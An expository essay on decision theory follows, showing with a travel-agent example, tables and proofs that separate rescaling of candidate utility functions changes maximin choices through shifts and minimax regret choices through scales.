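# How maximin and minimax regret respond when each candidate utility function is rescaled separately

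## What are separate and common rescalings of utility hypotheses?

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent could take, with higher numbers for better options. Textbook decision theory usually assumes that the agent knows its own utility function and is unsure about the facts. Sometimes, though, the agent is unsure about the function itself. A person can be torn between two moral theories that value the same acts differently, and a program that books flights for a customer may have only limited information about what the customer likes.

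An agent in this position can choose by looking at the worst case. Under maximin, the agent takes the option whose lowest utility is highest. Under minimax regret, the agent takes the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Neither rule needs probabilities for the candidate functions, but both compare numbers from different functions. These comparisons need care because the zero point and unit of a utility function are set by convention.

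### A travel agent with two guesses

Suppose a travel agent has to book a holiday today for a client who isn't answering the phone. The remaining packages are a week on the beach (x), a city break (y) and a mountain trek (z). The client wants either a rest (hypothesis A) or an adventure (hypothesis B), and the agent can't tell which.

| Option | Utility under A | Utility under B |
|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 10 | 0 |
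| y (city) | 6 | 4 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 9 |

Each candidate function is a *utility hypothesis*, u_A or u_B here and u_h in general. The three packages make up the *menu*.

A holiday can go well or badly, so each cell holds an expected utility, which is the average utility over the ways the holiday might go, weighted by their probabilities. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes an agent with two actions, one leading to a single known world and the other to a complicated lottery over many worlds. A candidate utility function assigns a value to every one of those worlds, but the choice depends only on the value of the known world and the expected value of the lottery, so each hypothesis needs just one number per option.

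Under *maximin*, the agent chooses the option whose row has the highest minimum. The minima are 0 for the beach, 4 for the city and 0 for the trek, so the agent books the city break.

*Minimax regret* first computes the *regret* of each option under each hypothesis, which is the utility of the best option on the menu under that hypothesis minus the utility of the option in question. In symbols, the regret of option d under h is max u_h(d′) − u_h(d), where d′ ranges over the menu. The rule then picks the option whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) describes this rule for a system that knows only that a user's utility function lies in a set of possible ones.

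If A is right, the best package is the beach, at 10. If B is right, it is the trek, at 9. Subtracting gives:

| Option | Lowest utility | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| y (city) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The city break wins again, but the two rules rank the beach and the trek differently. Maximin ties them for last, while minimax regret puts the beach ahead because its maximum regret is 9 and the trek's is 10.

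The two rules also differ in what they count as a bad case. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) compares them for planning problems with only partial information about the rewards, and describes both as games against an adversary who picks the hypothesis after the agent has chosen. Under maximin the adversary tries to leave the agent with as little utility as possible, while under minimax regret it tries to maximise how much more the agent could have got from another option. Minimax regret therefore penalises an option under a hypothesis only if another option would have done better under that same hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier find this the more intuitive measure, and it also guarantees that, whichever hypothesis is right, no other package would have beaten the city break by more than 5.

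The guaranteed value of five has no common unit yet, because it covers two hypotheses and we have not assumed that a unit under A is worth the same as a unit under B.

### Why a utility function has no natural zero or unit

The usual source of utility numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two lotteries and that the rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes that for any prize between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is as good as the prize (continuity), and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order (independence). Under these assumptions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers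 the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive scale and a shift, meaning that if u is one such function, then all such functions are exactly the functions a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example about choosing a holiday. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. Each utility on the second scale is four times the one on the first, plus one, and both scales represent the same preferences.

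It is easy to see why no other freedom remains. Take two functions, F and G, that represent the same preferences, and let p be the chance of the best outcome that makes a lottery between best and worst exactly as good as some outcome o. Since F gives the lottery and o the same expected utility,

F(o) = p·F(best) + (1 − p)·F(worst).

Rearranged, p = (F(o) − F(worst)) / (F(best) − F(worst)). The same equation holds for G with the same p, because p depends only on the agent's preferences. So F and G place o at the same fraction of the way up from worst to best, which means that multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns one function into the other. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a similar proof, which first rescales each function so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then undoes the rescaling. Conversely, multiplying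 every utility by a positive a and adding b does the same to every expected utility, so it doesn't change the order of the lotteries. A negative a would reverse the order.

Temperature works the same way. The zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary choices, and Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. A day at 20°C is not meaningfully twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. But ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit these rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

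In the travel agent's table, the numbers 10, 6, 0 mean that, if A is right, the client would be indifferent between the city break and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the beach and a 40 per cent chance of the trek. The numbers 110, 106, 100 mean the same thing. In the B column, 0, 4, 9 mean that, if B is right, the client would be indifferent between the city break and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of the trek and a 5/9 chance of the beach. Neither column contains any other information about the client's preferences.

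Anyone who needs definite numbers for utilities has to adopt a convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, estimates how strongly choices respond to differences in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities and halving the estimated sensitivity would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The study therefore sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 before estimating anything, which is harmless when there is only one utility function.

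### One change of units, or one for each hypothesis

The theorem applies to each utility function separately, so the scale and shift of u_A can be chosen independently of those of u_B. A *separate affine rescaling* replaces every u_h with a_h·u_h + b_h, where each hypothesis h has its own positive scale a_h and its own shift b_h. A *common rescaling* applies the same transformation to every hypothesis.

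Suppose two thermometers in different rooms both read in Celsius. Converting both to Fahrenheit is a common rescaling, and the hotter room still has the higher reading. Converting only one is a separate rescaling, and the readings no longer show which room is hotter. They also can't show this if the thermometers are unmarked and nobody knows which scale each one uses.

Here is the table again after each kind of rescaling. The common rescaling doubles every number and adds 1. The separate rescaling doubles the B column and leaves the A column unchanged.

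| Option | Original A, B | Common rescaling A, B | Separate rescaling A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 10, 0 | 21, 1 | 10, 0 |
| y (city) | 6, 4 | 13, 9 | 6, 8 |
| z (trek) | 0, 9 | 1, 19 | 0, 18 |

All three versions describe the same client under either hypothesis taken alone. They differ in what they imply about A and B together, which involves two distinct kinds of claim.

A *level comparison* concerns how good options are, such as the claim that the beach, if A is right, is better for the client than the trek is if B is right. A *unit comparison* concerns the size of gains, such as the claim that getting the beach instead of the trek, if A is right, is a bigger gain than getting the trek instead of the beach is if B is right. Both claims are true on the original numbers, which give 10 against 9 in each case. Both are still true after the common rescaling, which gives 21 against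 19 for the levels and 20 against 18 for the gains. Both are false after the separate rescaling, which gives 10 against 18 in each case. One claim can also become false while the other stays true. If we add 5 to every original utility under B, the trek rises to 14 and the level claim becomes false, but the gain from beach to trek is still 9, so the unit claim is still true.

These distinctions come from welfare economics, where the functions belong to different people. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, counts a comparison between two people's utilities as meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted transformation of the utility functions. By that test, neither sort of comparison is meaningful when each function can be given its own affine rescaling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* puts the same idea in terms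 of information. Multiplying everybody's welfare by ten may be no more significant than changing the unit of length, and two sets of numbers that differ only in such ways contain the same information.

The same problem arises for an agent who is unsure what to value. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* starts with Alice and Bob, whose separate utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The paper then turns to a person who is uncertain between two moral theories. Under average utilitarianism, it is wrong to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. Under total utilitarianism, it is wrong to refuse, since four times as many people with half the average wellbeing have twice the total. Neither theory determines whether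 the first wrong is worse than the second.

Comparing utilities across separate utility functions requires something that the functions themselves don't contain. List argues that preferences and behaviour don't settle such comparisons, but that we might still settle them on other grounds, for instance by treating certain states of affairs as equally significant for everyone.

It is also easy to introduce a separate rescaling without noticing. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's values by a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ordering of outcomes. The paper uses two conventions to pick one list from these multiples, requiring either that the weights sum to 1 or that their squares do. Either convention works for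 finding one person's ordering, but switching between them can rescale two hypotheses separately. For example, the candidate lists (1, 0) and (½, ½) both sum to 1. Under the other convention, (1, 0) stays the same and (½, ½) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71), which scales up every utility under the second hypothesis by about 41 per cent relative to the first.

A version of List's test applies to decision rules. A rule has *invariance* under a transformation if the transformation never changes how the rule ranks the options, whatever the table. One table on which the ranking changes therefore refutes invariance, but one unchanged ranking doesn't establish it. Maximin is sensitive to separate shifts, and minimax regret to separate scales. The same problem affects some rules that don't focus on the worst case. Boutilier (2003) found that an agent who puts probabilities on the utility functions and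 averages over them also makes decisions that depend on how each function is represented.

### Uncertainty about the world is different

Most introductions to maximin and minimax regret use tables like the travel agent's, except that the columns stand for states of the world. The problem of separate rescaling doesn't normally arise in those tables.

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state, and a single utility function covers all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walk in uncertain weather. Taking an umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll whether or not it rains. "Comfortable stroll" therefore appears in both columns with the same utility, and doubling only the rain column would give the same outcome two different values. Savage also requires that the agent's ranking of outcomes not depend on which state is actual,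 an axiom known as State Neutrality.

Suppose instead that the travel agent knows the client's tastes and is unsure only about the weather. The numbers are the same as before, 10, 6, 0 for sunshine and 0, 4, 9 for snow, but they now describe one client, who slightly prefers a beach week in sunshine (10) to a trek in snow (9). Adding 5 to the snow column would reverse that preference and so misrepresent the client. Only a common rescaling is allowed. In the original story, adding 5 to the B column contradicts nothing, because A and B describe two possible clients and no single person's preferences cover both columns.

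The contrast is not always sharp. In health insurance, for example, the same sum of money may be worth more or less to a person depending on whether they are ill, so economists have developed theories in which utility varies with the state. In these theories, the shared scale across states needs its own justification, whereas the standard case includes it from the start.

Minimax regret began in settings with a shared scale. Regan and Boutilier trace it to Savage, who suggested the rule without endorsing it, and Hyafil and Boutilier describe its use for uncertain utility functions as a recent extension of its more general use under uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier's method partly keeps the shared scale, because it asks the user whether a particular reward is at least some number b, and an answer makes sense only if b already has a place on a scale. The travel agent has asked the client no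 such question, and has two columns of numbers with no common zero or unit.

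## Which rescalings can change what maximin chooses?

Adding the same number to every utility under B leaves the client's preferences under B unchanged, but it can change which holiday maximin chooses. The table below keeps the A column and shifts the B column by 0, 10 and −20. The column beside each version of B shows the lower of the A and B utilities in each row.

| Option | A | B | Lowest | B + 10 | Lowest | B − 20 | Lowest |
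|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| y (city) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 6 | −16 | −16 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | −11 | −11 |

Moving the zero point of B can change which holiday maximin chooses. It chooses the city break with no shift, the beach when 10 is added to B, and the trek when 20 is subtracted from B.

If we add 10 to B, no number in the B column is below any number in the A column, so every minimum comes from A and maximin ranks the packages exactly as A does. If we subtract 20 from B, every minimum comes from B and maximin ranks the packages as B does. In general, a hypothesis whose numbers are all lower than those of every other hypothesis determines the maximin ranking by itself, however many other hypotheses there are. Similarly, the lowest state determines the ranking by itself when "payoff ranges do not overlap", in the words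 of Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2007).

We can give any hypothesis this control by subtracting a large enough constant from its utilities. A hypothesis can also gain it by accident. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to accept a moral theory that counts harms, on a scale from −100 to 0, or one that counts benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Maximin would follow the harm theory on every menu, only because its proponents record harms as negative numbers.

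Smaller shifts can change the choice too. If we add c to B, the city break wins for any c between −4 and 6, the beach wins above 6 and the trek wins below −4. These changes happen well before one hypothesis supplies every minimum, which B does only when c is −9 or less and A only when c is 10 or more. The two utility functions don't determine a correct value of c, so the city break's ten-unit range isn't a margin of safety against errors in c.

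### Changing the unit of one hypothesis

Changing the scale of a utility function can also change what maximin chooses. In the version of the table where B is 10, 14, 19, maximin chooses the beach. Multiplying B by 0.1 gives 1, 1.4, 1.9. The minima are then 1 for the beach, 1.4 for the city break and 0 for the trek, so maximin chooses the city break. The choice changes at a multiplier of 0.6, where the beach and the city break tie at 6.

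In the original table, by contrast, changing B's unit doesn't affect what maximin chooses. Multiplying B by any positive k gives 0, 4k and 9k. The minimum is still 0 for the beach, because of B, and for the trek, because of A. The city break's minimum is the smaller of 6 and 4k, which is always positive, so maximin still chooses the city break.

The results differ because the zeros are in different places. Multiplying by a positive number leaves zero in place and keeps positive numbers positive. In the original table, each hypothesis has its zero at the package it ranks last, and only the city break is above zero under both. After we add 10 to B, all three packages are well above B's zero, and multiplying by 0.1 lowers all their utilities towards it, the beach by 9 and the trek by 17.1. When utilities are far from zero, a change of unit moves them a long way in the same direction, so it has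 much the same effect as a shift.

### Only common rescalings always preserve the ranking

Suppose each hypothesis h has its own rescaling φ_h(t) = a_h·t + b_h, with a_h positive. *Maximin's ranking survives on every possible table if and only if all the φ_h are the same function.*

One half of the proof covers the case where every hypothesis has the same φ. Because φ is increasing, the lowest number in each row is still the lowest after rescaling, so an option whose minimum was m now has minimum φ(m). This preserves the order of the minima, including ties, so maximin's choice doesn't change.

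For the other half, suppose two of the functions differ. Then they send some value t to different numbers, and we can label their hypotheses A and B so that φ_A(t) < φ_B(t). To build two options whose order flips, let M be a very large number and ε a very small positive one.

| Option | A | B | Minimum before | Minimum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | t | M | t | φ_A(t) |
| q | M | t − ε | t − ε | φ_B(t − ε) |

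Before the rescaling, p wins by ε. Afterwards q wins, because φ_B(t) is greater than φ_A(t), and φ_B(t − ε) is too if ε is small enough. M only has to be large enough never to be the minimum. Any other hypotheses can give M to both options.

With t = 5, ε = 1 and M = 20, option p has utility 5 under A and 20 under B, and option q has 20 under A and 4 under B. Maximin chooses p, because its lowest utility is 5 and q's is 4. Adding 10 to B alone raises p's utility under B to 30 and q's to 14. The lowest utilities are then 5 for p and 14 for q, so maximin chooses q.

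The theorem is about all tables at once. A separate rescaling may leave maximin's choice unchanged on a particular table, as changing B's unit did on the original one, but an agent can't count on that before seeing the menu.

Welfare economics has a closely related result about leximin, which refines maximin by breaking ties on the second-worst utility, then the third-worst, and so on. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that adding a different constant to each person's utilities can change how leximin ranks options, even if everyone's utilities have a common unit. These shifts don't change the ranking by total utility, because each person's constant adds the same amount to every option's total.

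### Free shifts can make any Pareto-optimal option win

An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. All three holidays are Pareto-optimal, and each of them won in the first table. More generally, if the agent may choose the shifts freely, maximin can select any Pareto-optimal option on any menu.

If x is a Pareto-optimal option, setting b_h = −u_h(x) for every hypothesis h makes x win under maximin. Then x scores 0 under every hypothesis, and any other option d scores u_h(d) − u_h(x) under h. If d never scores below 0, it is at least as good as x under every hypothesis. Because x is Pareto-optimal, d must then have the same utilities as x, so the two tie. Every other option scores below 0 under some hypothesis, so its lowest score is below x's.

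| Package we want to win | Shift to A | Shift to B | Minima for x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | −10 | 0 | 0, −4, −10 |
| y (city) | −6 | −4 | −4, 0, −6 |
| z (trek) | 0 | −9 | −9, −5, 0 |

No shift can make x win if d is better than x under every hypothesis, because d always has the higher minimum. If d is at least as good everywhere and better only somewhere, x can tie with d but can't beat it. Both results still hold if we also rescale the units or apply a different increasing function to the utilities under each hypothesis. When the zero points are free, maximin therefore rules out only the options that are worse than some other option under every hypothesis, and the choice among the rest depends on where the zeros are set.

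Engineers use this freedom deliberately. In multi-objective optimisation, a designer wants to improve several quantities, such as cost, weight and strength, and often looks for Pareto-optimal designs. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) describes software in which the user enters a reference point, a list of target levels for the objectives. In its simplest form, the program subtracts the targets from what each design achieves and maximises the smallest surplus, which is maximin with the targets as shifts. *A novel multiobjective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition and multi-reference points strategy* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses many reference points to find a well-spread selection of Pareto-optimal designs for several problems, including a rocket injector.

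Moving the reference point can make maximin choose an option that no weighted sum of the objectives would select. Suppose the city break were worth 3 under B instead of 4. Its weighted sum would beat the beach's only if the weight on A were below 3/7, and the trek's only if that weight were above 1/2, so no weights would select it. It would still be Pareto-optimal, and shifting A by −6 and B by −3 would make maximin choose it.

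Wierzbicki also warns about ties. Suppose the agency sells a second city break with a worse hotel, worth 5 under A and 4 under B. Both city breaks have a minimum of 4, so maximin is indifferent between them, even though the original is better under A and no worse under B. Wierzbicki therefore advises using plain max-min "with extreme care, if at all", and recommends a slightly modified function that avoids such ties.

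In decision-support software, the reference point reflects the levels the user has said would be satisfactory. The travel agent's zeros affect the choice in exactly the same way, even though they are arbitrary.

### Does maximin need only an ordering?

Introductions to decision theory often say that maximin needs only ordinal utility, meaning numbers whose order matters but whose differences don't. *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) makes this claim and contrasts maximin with the optimism-pessimism rule, which needs meaningful differences because it takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. A university handout, *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, also lists maximin among the principles that depend on "ordinal payoffs only". *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) relies on the same fact when it replaces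 every payoff in a table with its arctangent, which squeezes an unlimited range of numbers into a limited one. Maximin still selects the same options.

The claim is correct if we apply the same increasing transformation φ to the whole table. φ doesn't have to be a straight line, because the first half of the proof above used only the fact that it is increasing. If we square every number in the original table, A becomes 100, 36, 0 and B becomes 0, 16, 81. The minima are 0, 16 and 0, and the ranking is the same as before.

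Squaring does destroy unit comparisons. In the original table, swapping the beach for the city break lowers utility by 4 if A is right and raises it by 4 if B is right. After squaring, it lowers utility by 64 or raises it by 16. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines a common unit as a good, possibly hypothetical, such that an extra amount t of it raises everyone's utility by t. Applying the same increasing transformation to all the utilities generally leaves them without such a unit. This doesn't change what maximin chooses, because maximin compares only levels, not gains.

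Although maximin needs only ordinal information, it needs one ordering of every cell in the table, not just a ranking of the options under each hypothesis. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) gives the example of Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate, dislikes all other chocolate and has found an unmarked bar. Alex would rather eat the bar if it is Swiss and leave it if it is American. Maximin's recommendation also depends on whether missing a Swiss bar is worse than eating an American one. Alex would eat the bar whenever it might be Swiss, so for Alex missing a Swiss bar must be worse.

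In Alex's case, one person can compare the two disappointments. The travel agent has one ranking under A and another under B, but there is no one whose preferences cover both. If the agent knew only those two rankings, any numbers that preserved their order would represent them equally well, and the previous result shows that maximin could choose any of the three packages, depending on the numbers used.

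D'Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is preferable because it needs only an ordering of levels, which is less to find out than a common unit. They think this advantage is illusory once comparisons between people are allowed at all. Their point seems even stronger for utility hypotheses, because it is hard to see how the travel agent could learn that a beach week under A is better than a trek under B without also getting some idea of how much better.

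The ordinal claim also assumes that each option has a sure utility under each hypothesis, but the cells in the travel agent's table are expected utilities. Suppose the city break's 4 under B is an average of 8 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, each with probability 1/2. The agency also has a spa hotel worth a sure 5 under both hypotheses. Maximin ranks the spa above the city break, by 5 to 4. If we square the utility of every outcome and then take averages, the city break is worth 36 under A and 32 under B, while the spa is worth 25 under both. Maximin now ranks the city break above the spa, by 32 to 25, even though we applied the same transformation under both hypotheses. Squaring changes which gambles the client would accept, so the new utilities no longer represent the client's original preferences. When the options include lotteries, only common affine transformations are always safe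 for maximin.

### What a shared anchor settles

A natural remedy is to find an outcome that all the hypotheses value equally, a *shared anchor*, and use it as a common zero. List's suggestion that we might treat certain states of affairs as equally significant for everyone would supply one. For the travel agent, the anchor might be the client staying at home with a full refund. Calling this an anchor makes the substantive claim that staying at home would be exactly as good for the client if A is right as if B is right.

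Suppose staying at home is the anchor, with utility 0 under both hypotheses in the original table. The agent can no longer shift one column on its own, because that would give staying at home two different utilities. An option that is better than the anchor under every hypothesis has a positive minimum in any units, so it always ranks above an option that is worse than the anchor under some hypothesis, which has a negative minimum. The city break is better than staying at home under both hypotheses, while the beach is only as good as staying at home under B, and the trek is only as good under A. The minimums of the beach and the trek therefore can't exceed 0, so maximin chooses the city break whatever the units.

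With a different anchor, the units can matter a great deal. Suppose the anchor is losing the money and getting no holiday, which both hypotheses value at −10. Adding 10 to every number in the table, which rescales both hypotheses in the same way, moves the anchor to 0. All three packages are now above the anchor under both hypotheses, and changing B's unit can make maximin choose any of them.

| Option | A | B | Lowest | B × 0.5 | Lowest | B × 2 | Lowest |
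|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| y (city) | 16 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| z (trek) | 10 | 19 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 38 | 10 |

*Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) proves a general version of this for the engineers' problem. If the zero point is fixed and the scales can be chosen freely, max-min can select any option x that is strictly better than the zero point on every objective, provided no other option beats x on all of them. The proof resembles the one for shifts. Dividing each objective's utilities by x's utility on that objective makes x score 1 on all of them. Another option could have a minimum above 1 only by beating x on every objective, which the assumption rules out.

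The anchor has to be an actual outcome. It is not enough to require the same shift for all hypotheses while each can be multiplied by its own positive factor. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule which ignores all such rescalings must also ignore fully separate ones, because any separate rescaling can be produced by two of these in a row. For example, we can add 10 to B alone in the original table in two steps. We first divide A by 10 and B by 20, then add 1 to both, which gives 2, 1.6, 1 for A and 1, 1.2, 1.45 for B. We then multiply A by 10 and B by 20, and subtract 10 from both. A is back to 10, 6, 0, but B is now 10, 14, 19. If staying at home started at 0 under both hypotheses, it would be at 1 under both after the first step, and at 0 under A and 10 under B after the second. An agent who insists that staying at home has the same utility under both hypotheses would therefore reject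 the second step.

A second shared anchor, at a different utility level from the first, would also fix the units. Two points determine a straight line, so any rescaling that kept both anchors shared would have to be the same for every hypothesis.

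## Why does minimax regret ignore shifts but not scales?

Adding 10 to every utility under B changes the maximin choice from the city break to the beach but has no effect on minimax regret. Regret under B is the best package's utility under B minus the chosen package's, and adding 10 to both leaves the difference unchanged.

A change of unit doesn't cancel like this. Suppose we replace u_h by a_h·u_h + b_h, with a_h positive. The best option under h is still the best, so the new regret of an option d under h is

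[a_h·max u_h(d′) + b_h] − [a_h·u_h(d) + b_h] = a_h·[max u_h(d′) − u_h(d)].

The shift b_h appears in both brackets, so it cancels. The scale a_h multiplies both utilities and therefore the gap between them, so the new regret is a_h times the old one.

Much of minimax regret's appeal to infrastructure planners is that it ignores shifts. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider a planner deciding how much electricity generating capacity the UK should build. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will also have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure. That cost is hard to estimate, and it adds the same amount to the cost of every decision in the hydrogen scenario. It can strongly affect the choice under maximin, which here means minimising the highest cost. Minimax regret ignores it, so the planner needn't estimate it.

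Anderson and Zachary also ran a simulation with three decisions and two scenarios, drawing all six costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than the rule that minimises the highest cost (0.343). All six costs were on one scale, so the result doesn't apply to hypotheses whose units are unrelated.

### Multiplying one hypothesis by a constant

Multiplying B by 0.1, 1 or 10 multiplies the regrets under B by that factor and leaves the regrets under A unchanged.

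| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest, B × 0.1 | Largest, B × 1 | Largest, B × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| y (city) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| z (trek) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret chooses the beach in the first case, the city break in the second and the trek in the third. It chooses the beach for any multiplier below 4/9, the city break between 4/9 and 2, and the trek above 2. Maximin chooses the city break from this table whatever the multiplier.

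When B's multiplier is 0.1, the rule ranks the packages as A does, and when it is 10, the rule ranks them as B does. A large shift has a similar effect on maximin, but scaling gives one function less complete control over the ranking. However large B's multiplier is, options tied for best under B have no regret under B, so the rule ranks them by their regret under A.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty for agents that maximise a reward function. Multiplying the reward function by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but a policy that had a regret of 1 now has a regret of 10. A possible fix is to use *relative regret*, which is regret divided by the utility of the best option. The division cancels the unit, but Turner notes that a shift now changes the denominator. In the original table, the largest relative regret is 5/9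 for the city break and 1 for each of the others, so the city break wins. If we add 100 to B, the beach's largest relative regret falls to 9/109 and the beach wins.

### Which rescalings are always safe

A separate affine rescaling of each utility function preserves minimax regret's ranking on every possible table if and only if all the scales a_h are equal. The shifts can take any values.

If every utility function has the same scale a, every regret is multiplied by a. Each option's largest regret is then also multiplied by a, so the ranking can't change.

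If two scales differ, we can label their hypotheses so that a_A is greater than a_B. A menu of two options is then enough to produce a reversal. Let r be any positive number and ε a very small one.

| Option | Utility under A | Utility under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | r + ε | r | 0 |
| q | r | 0 | 0 | r + ε |

Before the rescaling, p's largest regret is r and q's is r + ε, so minimax regret chooses p. Afterwards, p's largest regret is a_A·r and q's is a_B·(r + ε). Since a_A is greater than a_B, q's is smaller if ε is small enough, so minimax regret now chooses q. Any other hypotheses can give p and q the same utility, so that neither has any regret under them.

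The beach and the trek are a pair of this kind. The beach has a regret of 9 under B and none under A, while the trek has a regret of 10 under A and none under B. If the city break sells out, an agent using minimax regret books the beach, because its largest regret is smaller. Raising B's scale by only 20 per cent increases the beach's largest regret to 10.8, so the agent books the trek instead.

### Scales act as weights

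After a rescaling, an agent using minimax regret chooses the option d that minimizes the maximum over h of a_h·r_h(d), where a_h is the scale factor for hypothesis h and r_h(d) is the original regret of d under h. The scale factors therefore act as weights on the hypotheses. An agent who deliberately counts B's regrets twice makes the same choices as one who records B's utilities in units half the size. Giving every hypothesis a weight of 1 is therefore no more neutral than the choice of units for the utilities.

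Engineers call the same formula weighted Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarization. They pick an ideal value for each objective, multiply each design's distance from the ideal by a weight, and choose the design whose largest weighted distance is smallest. If the ideal values are the best available on each objective, this is minimax regret with objectives in place of hypotheses. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) notes that such formulas are sensitive to the scales of the objectives, and that practitioners therefore often rescale the objectives first. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) cautions against reading the weights as the engineer's priorities, because the weights directly control the scaling of the distances.

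If the agent may choose the weights freely, minimax regret can select any Pareto-optimal option on a finite menu. *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization* (Helfrich, Perini and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the engineers' problem by weighting each objective by one over the favoured option's distance from the ideal. For regret, let x be the Pareto-optimal option we want selected, and give each hypothesis h the weight 1/r_h(x), so that every weighted regret of x is exactly 1. Any option d whose utilities differ from x's must be worse than x under at least one hypothesis, or x wouldn't be Pareto-optimal. Under that hypothesis d's weighted regret is above 1, so minimax regret selects x.

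This fails when x has zero regret under some hypothesis, because we can't divide by zero. Helfrich and colleagues avoid this by placing the ideal point strictly beyond every available option. That isn't possible with minimax regret, which is measured from the best option on the menu. Instead, we can give each such hypothesis a very large weight K. The weighted regret of x there is still 0, and any option worse than x there has positive regret, which multiplying by K raises above 1. A finite menu has a smallest positive regret, so one large enough K works for every rival. If x has no regret under any hypothesis, it is the best option under all of them and wins with any weights.

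| Package we want to win | Weight on A | Weight on B | Largest weighted regret for x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 1 | 1/9 | 1, 4, 10 |
| y (city) | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1.8, 1, 2.5 |
| z (trek) | 1/10 | 1 | 9, 5, 1 |

For the beach and the trek, K = 1 is already large enough.

Free scales thus affect minimax regret in the same way that free shifts affect maximin. A designer who wants to see the full range of trade-offs may welcome this. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024) recommends the weighted formula for training agents on several reward functions at once, partly because varying the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal policy. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves a similar result for a version that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. In both cases the user sets the weights on purpose, whereas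 nobody set the travel agent's weights.

Like maximin, the rule can tie an option with a better one. The second city break, with the worse hotel, is worth 5 under A and 4 under B, so its regrets are 5 and 5. The original's regrets are 4 and 5, so both options have a largest regret of 5. The formula in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* breaks such ties by adding a thousandth of the sum of the weighted distances. With equal weights, the original then scores 5.009 and the second break scores 5.010.

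### Maximin with the best options aligned

We can also get minimax regret by applying maximin after shifting each hypothesis so that its best available option scores 0. Here, that means subtracting 10 from A and 9 from B.

| Option | A − 10 | B − 9 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| y (city) | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| z (trek) | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Each shifted utility is the negative of a regret, so the lowest number in a row is the negative of the largest regret in that row. Maximin on the shifted table therefore ranks the packages as minimax regret ranks them on the original. Adding a constant to B beforehand would change B's best score by the same amount, so subtracting the best score would remove the constant.

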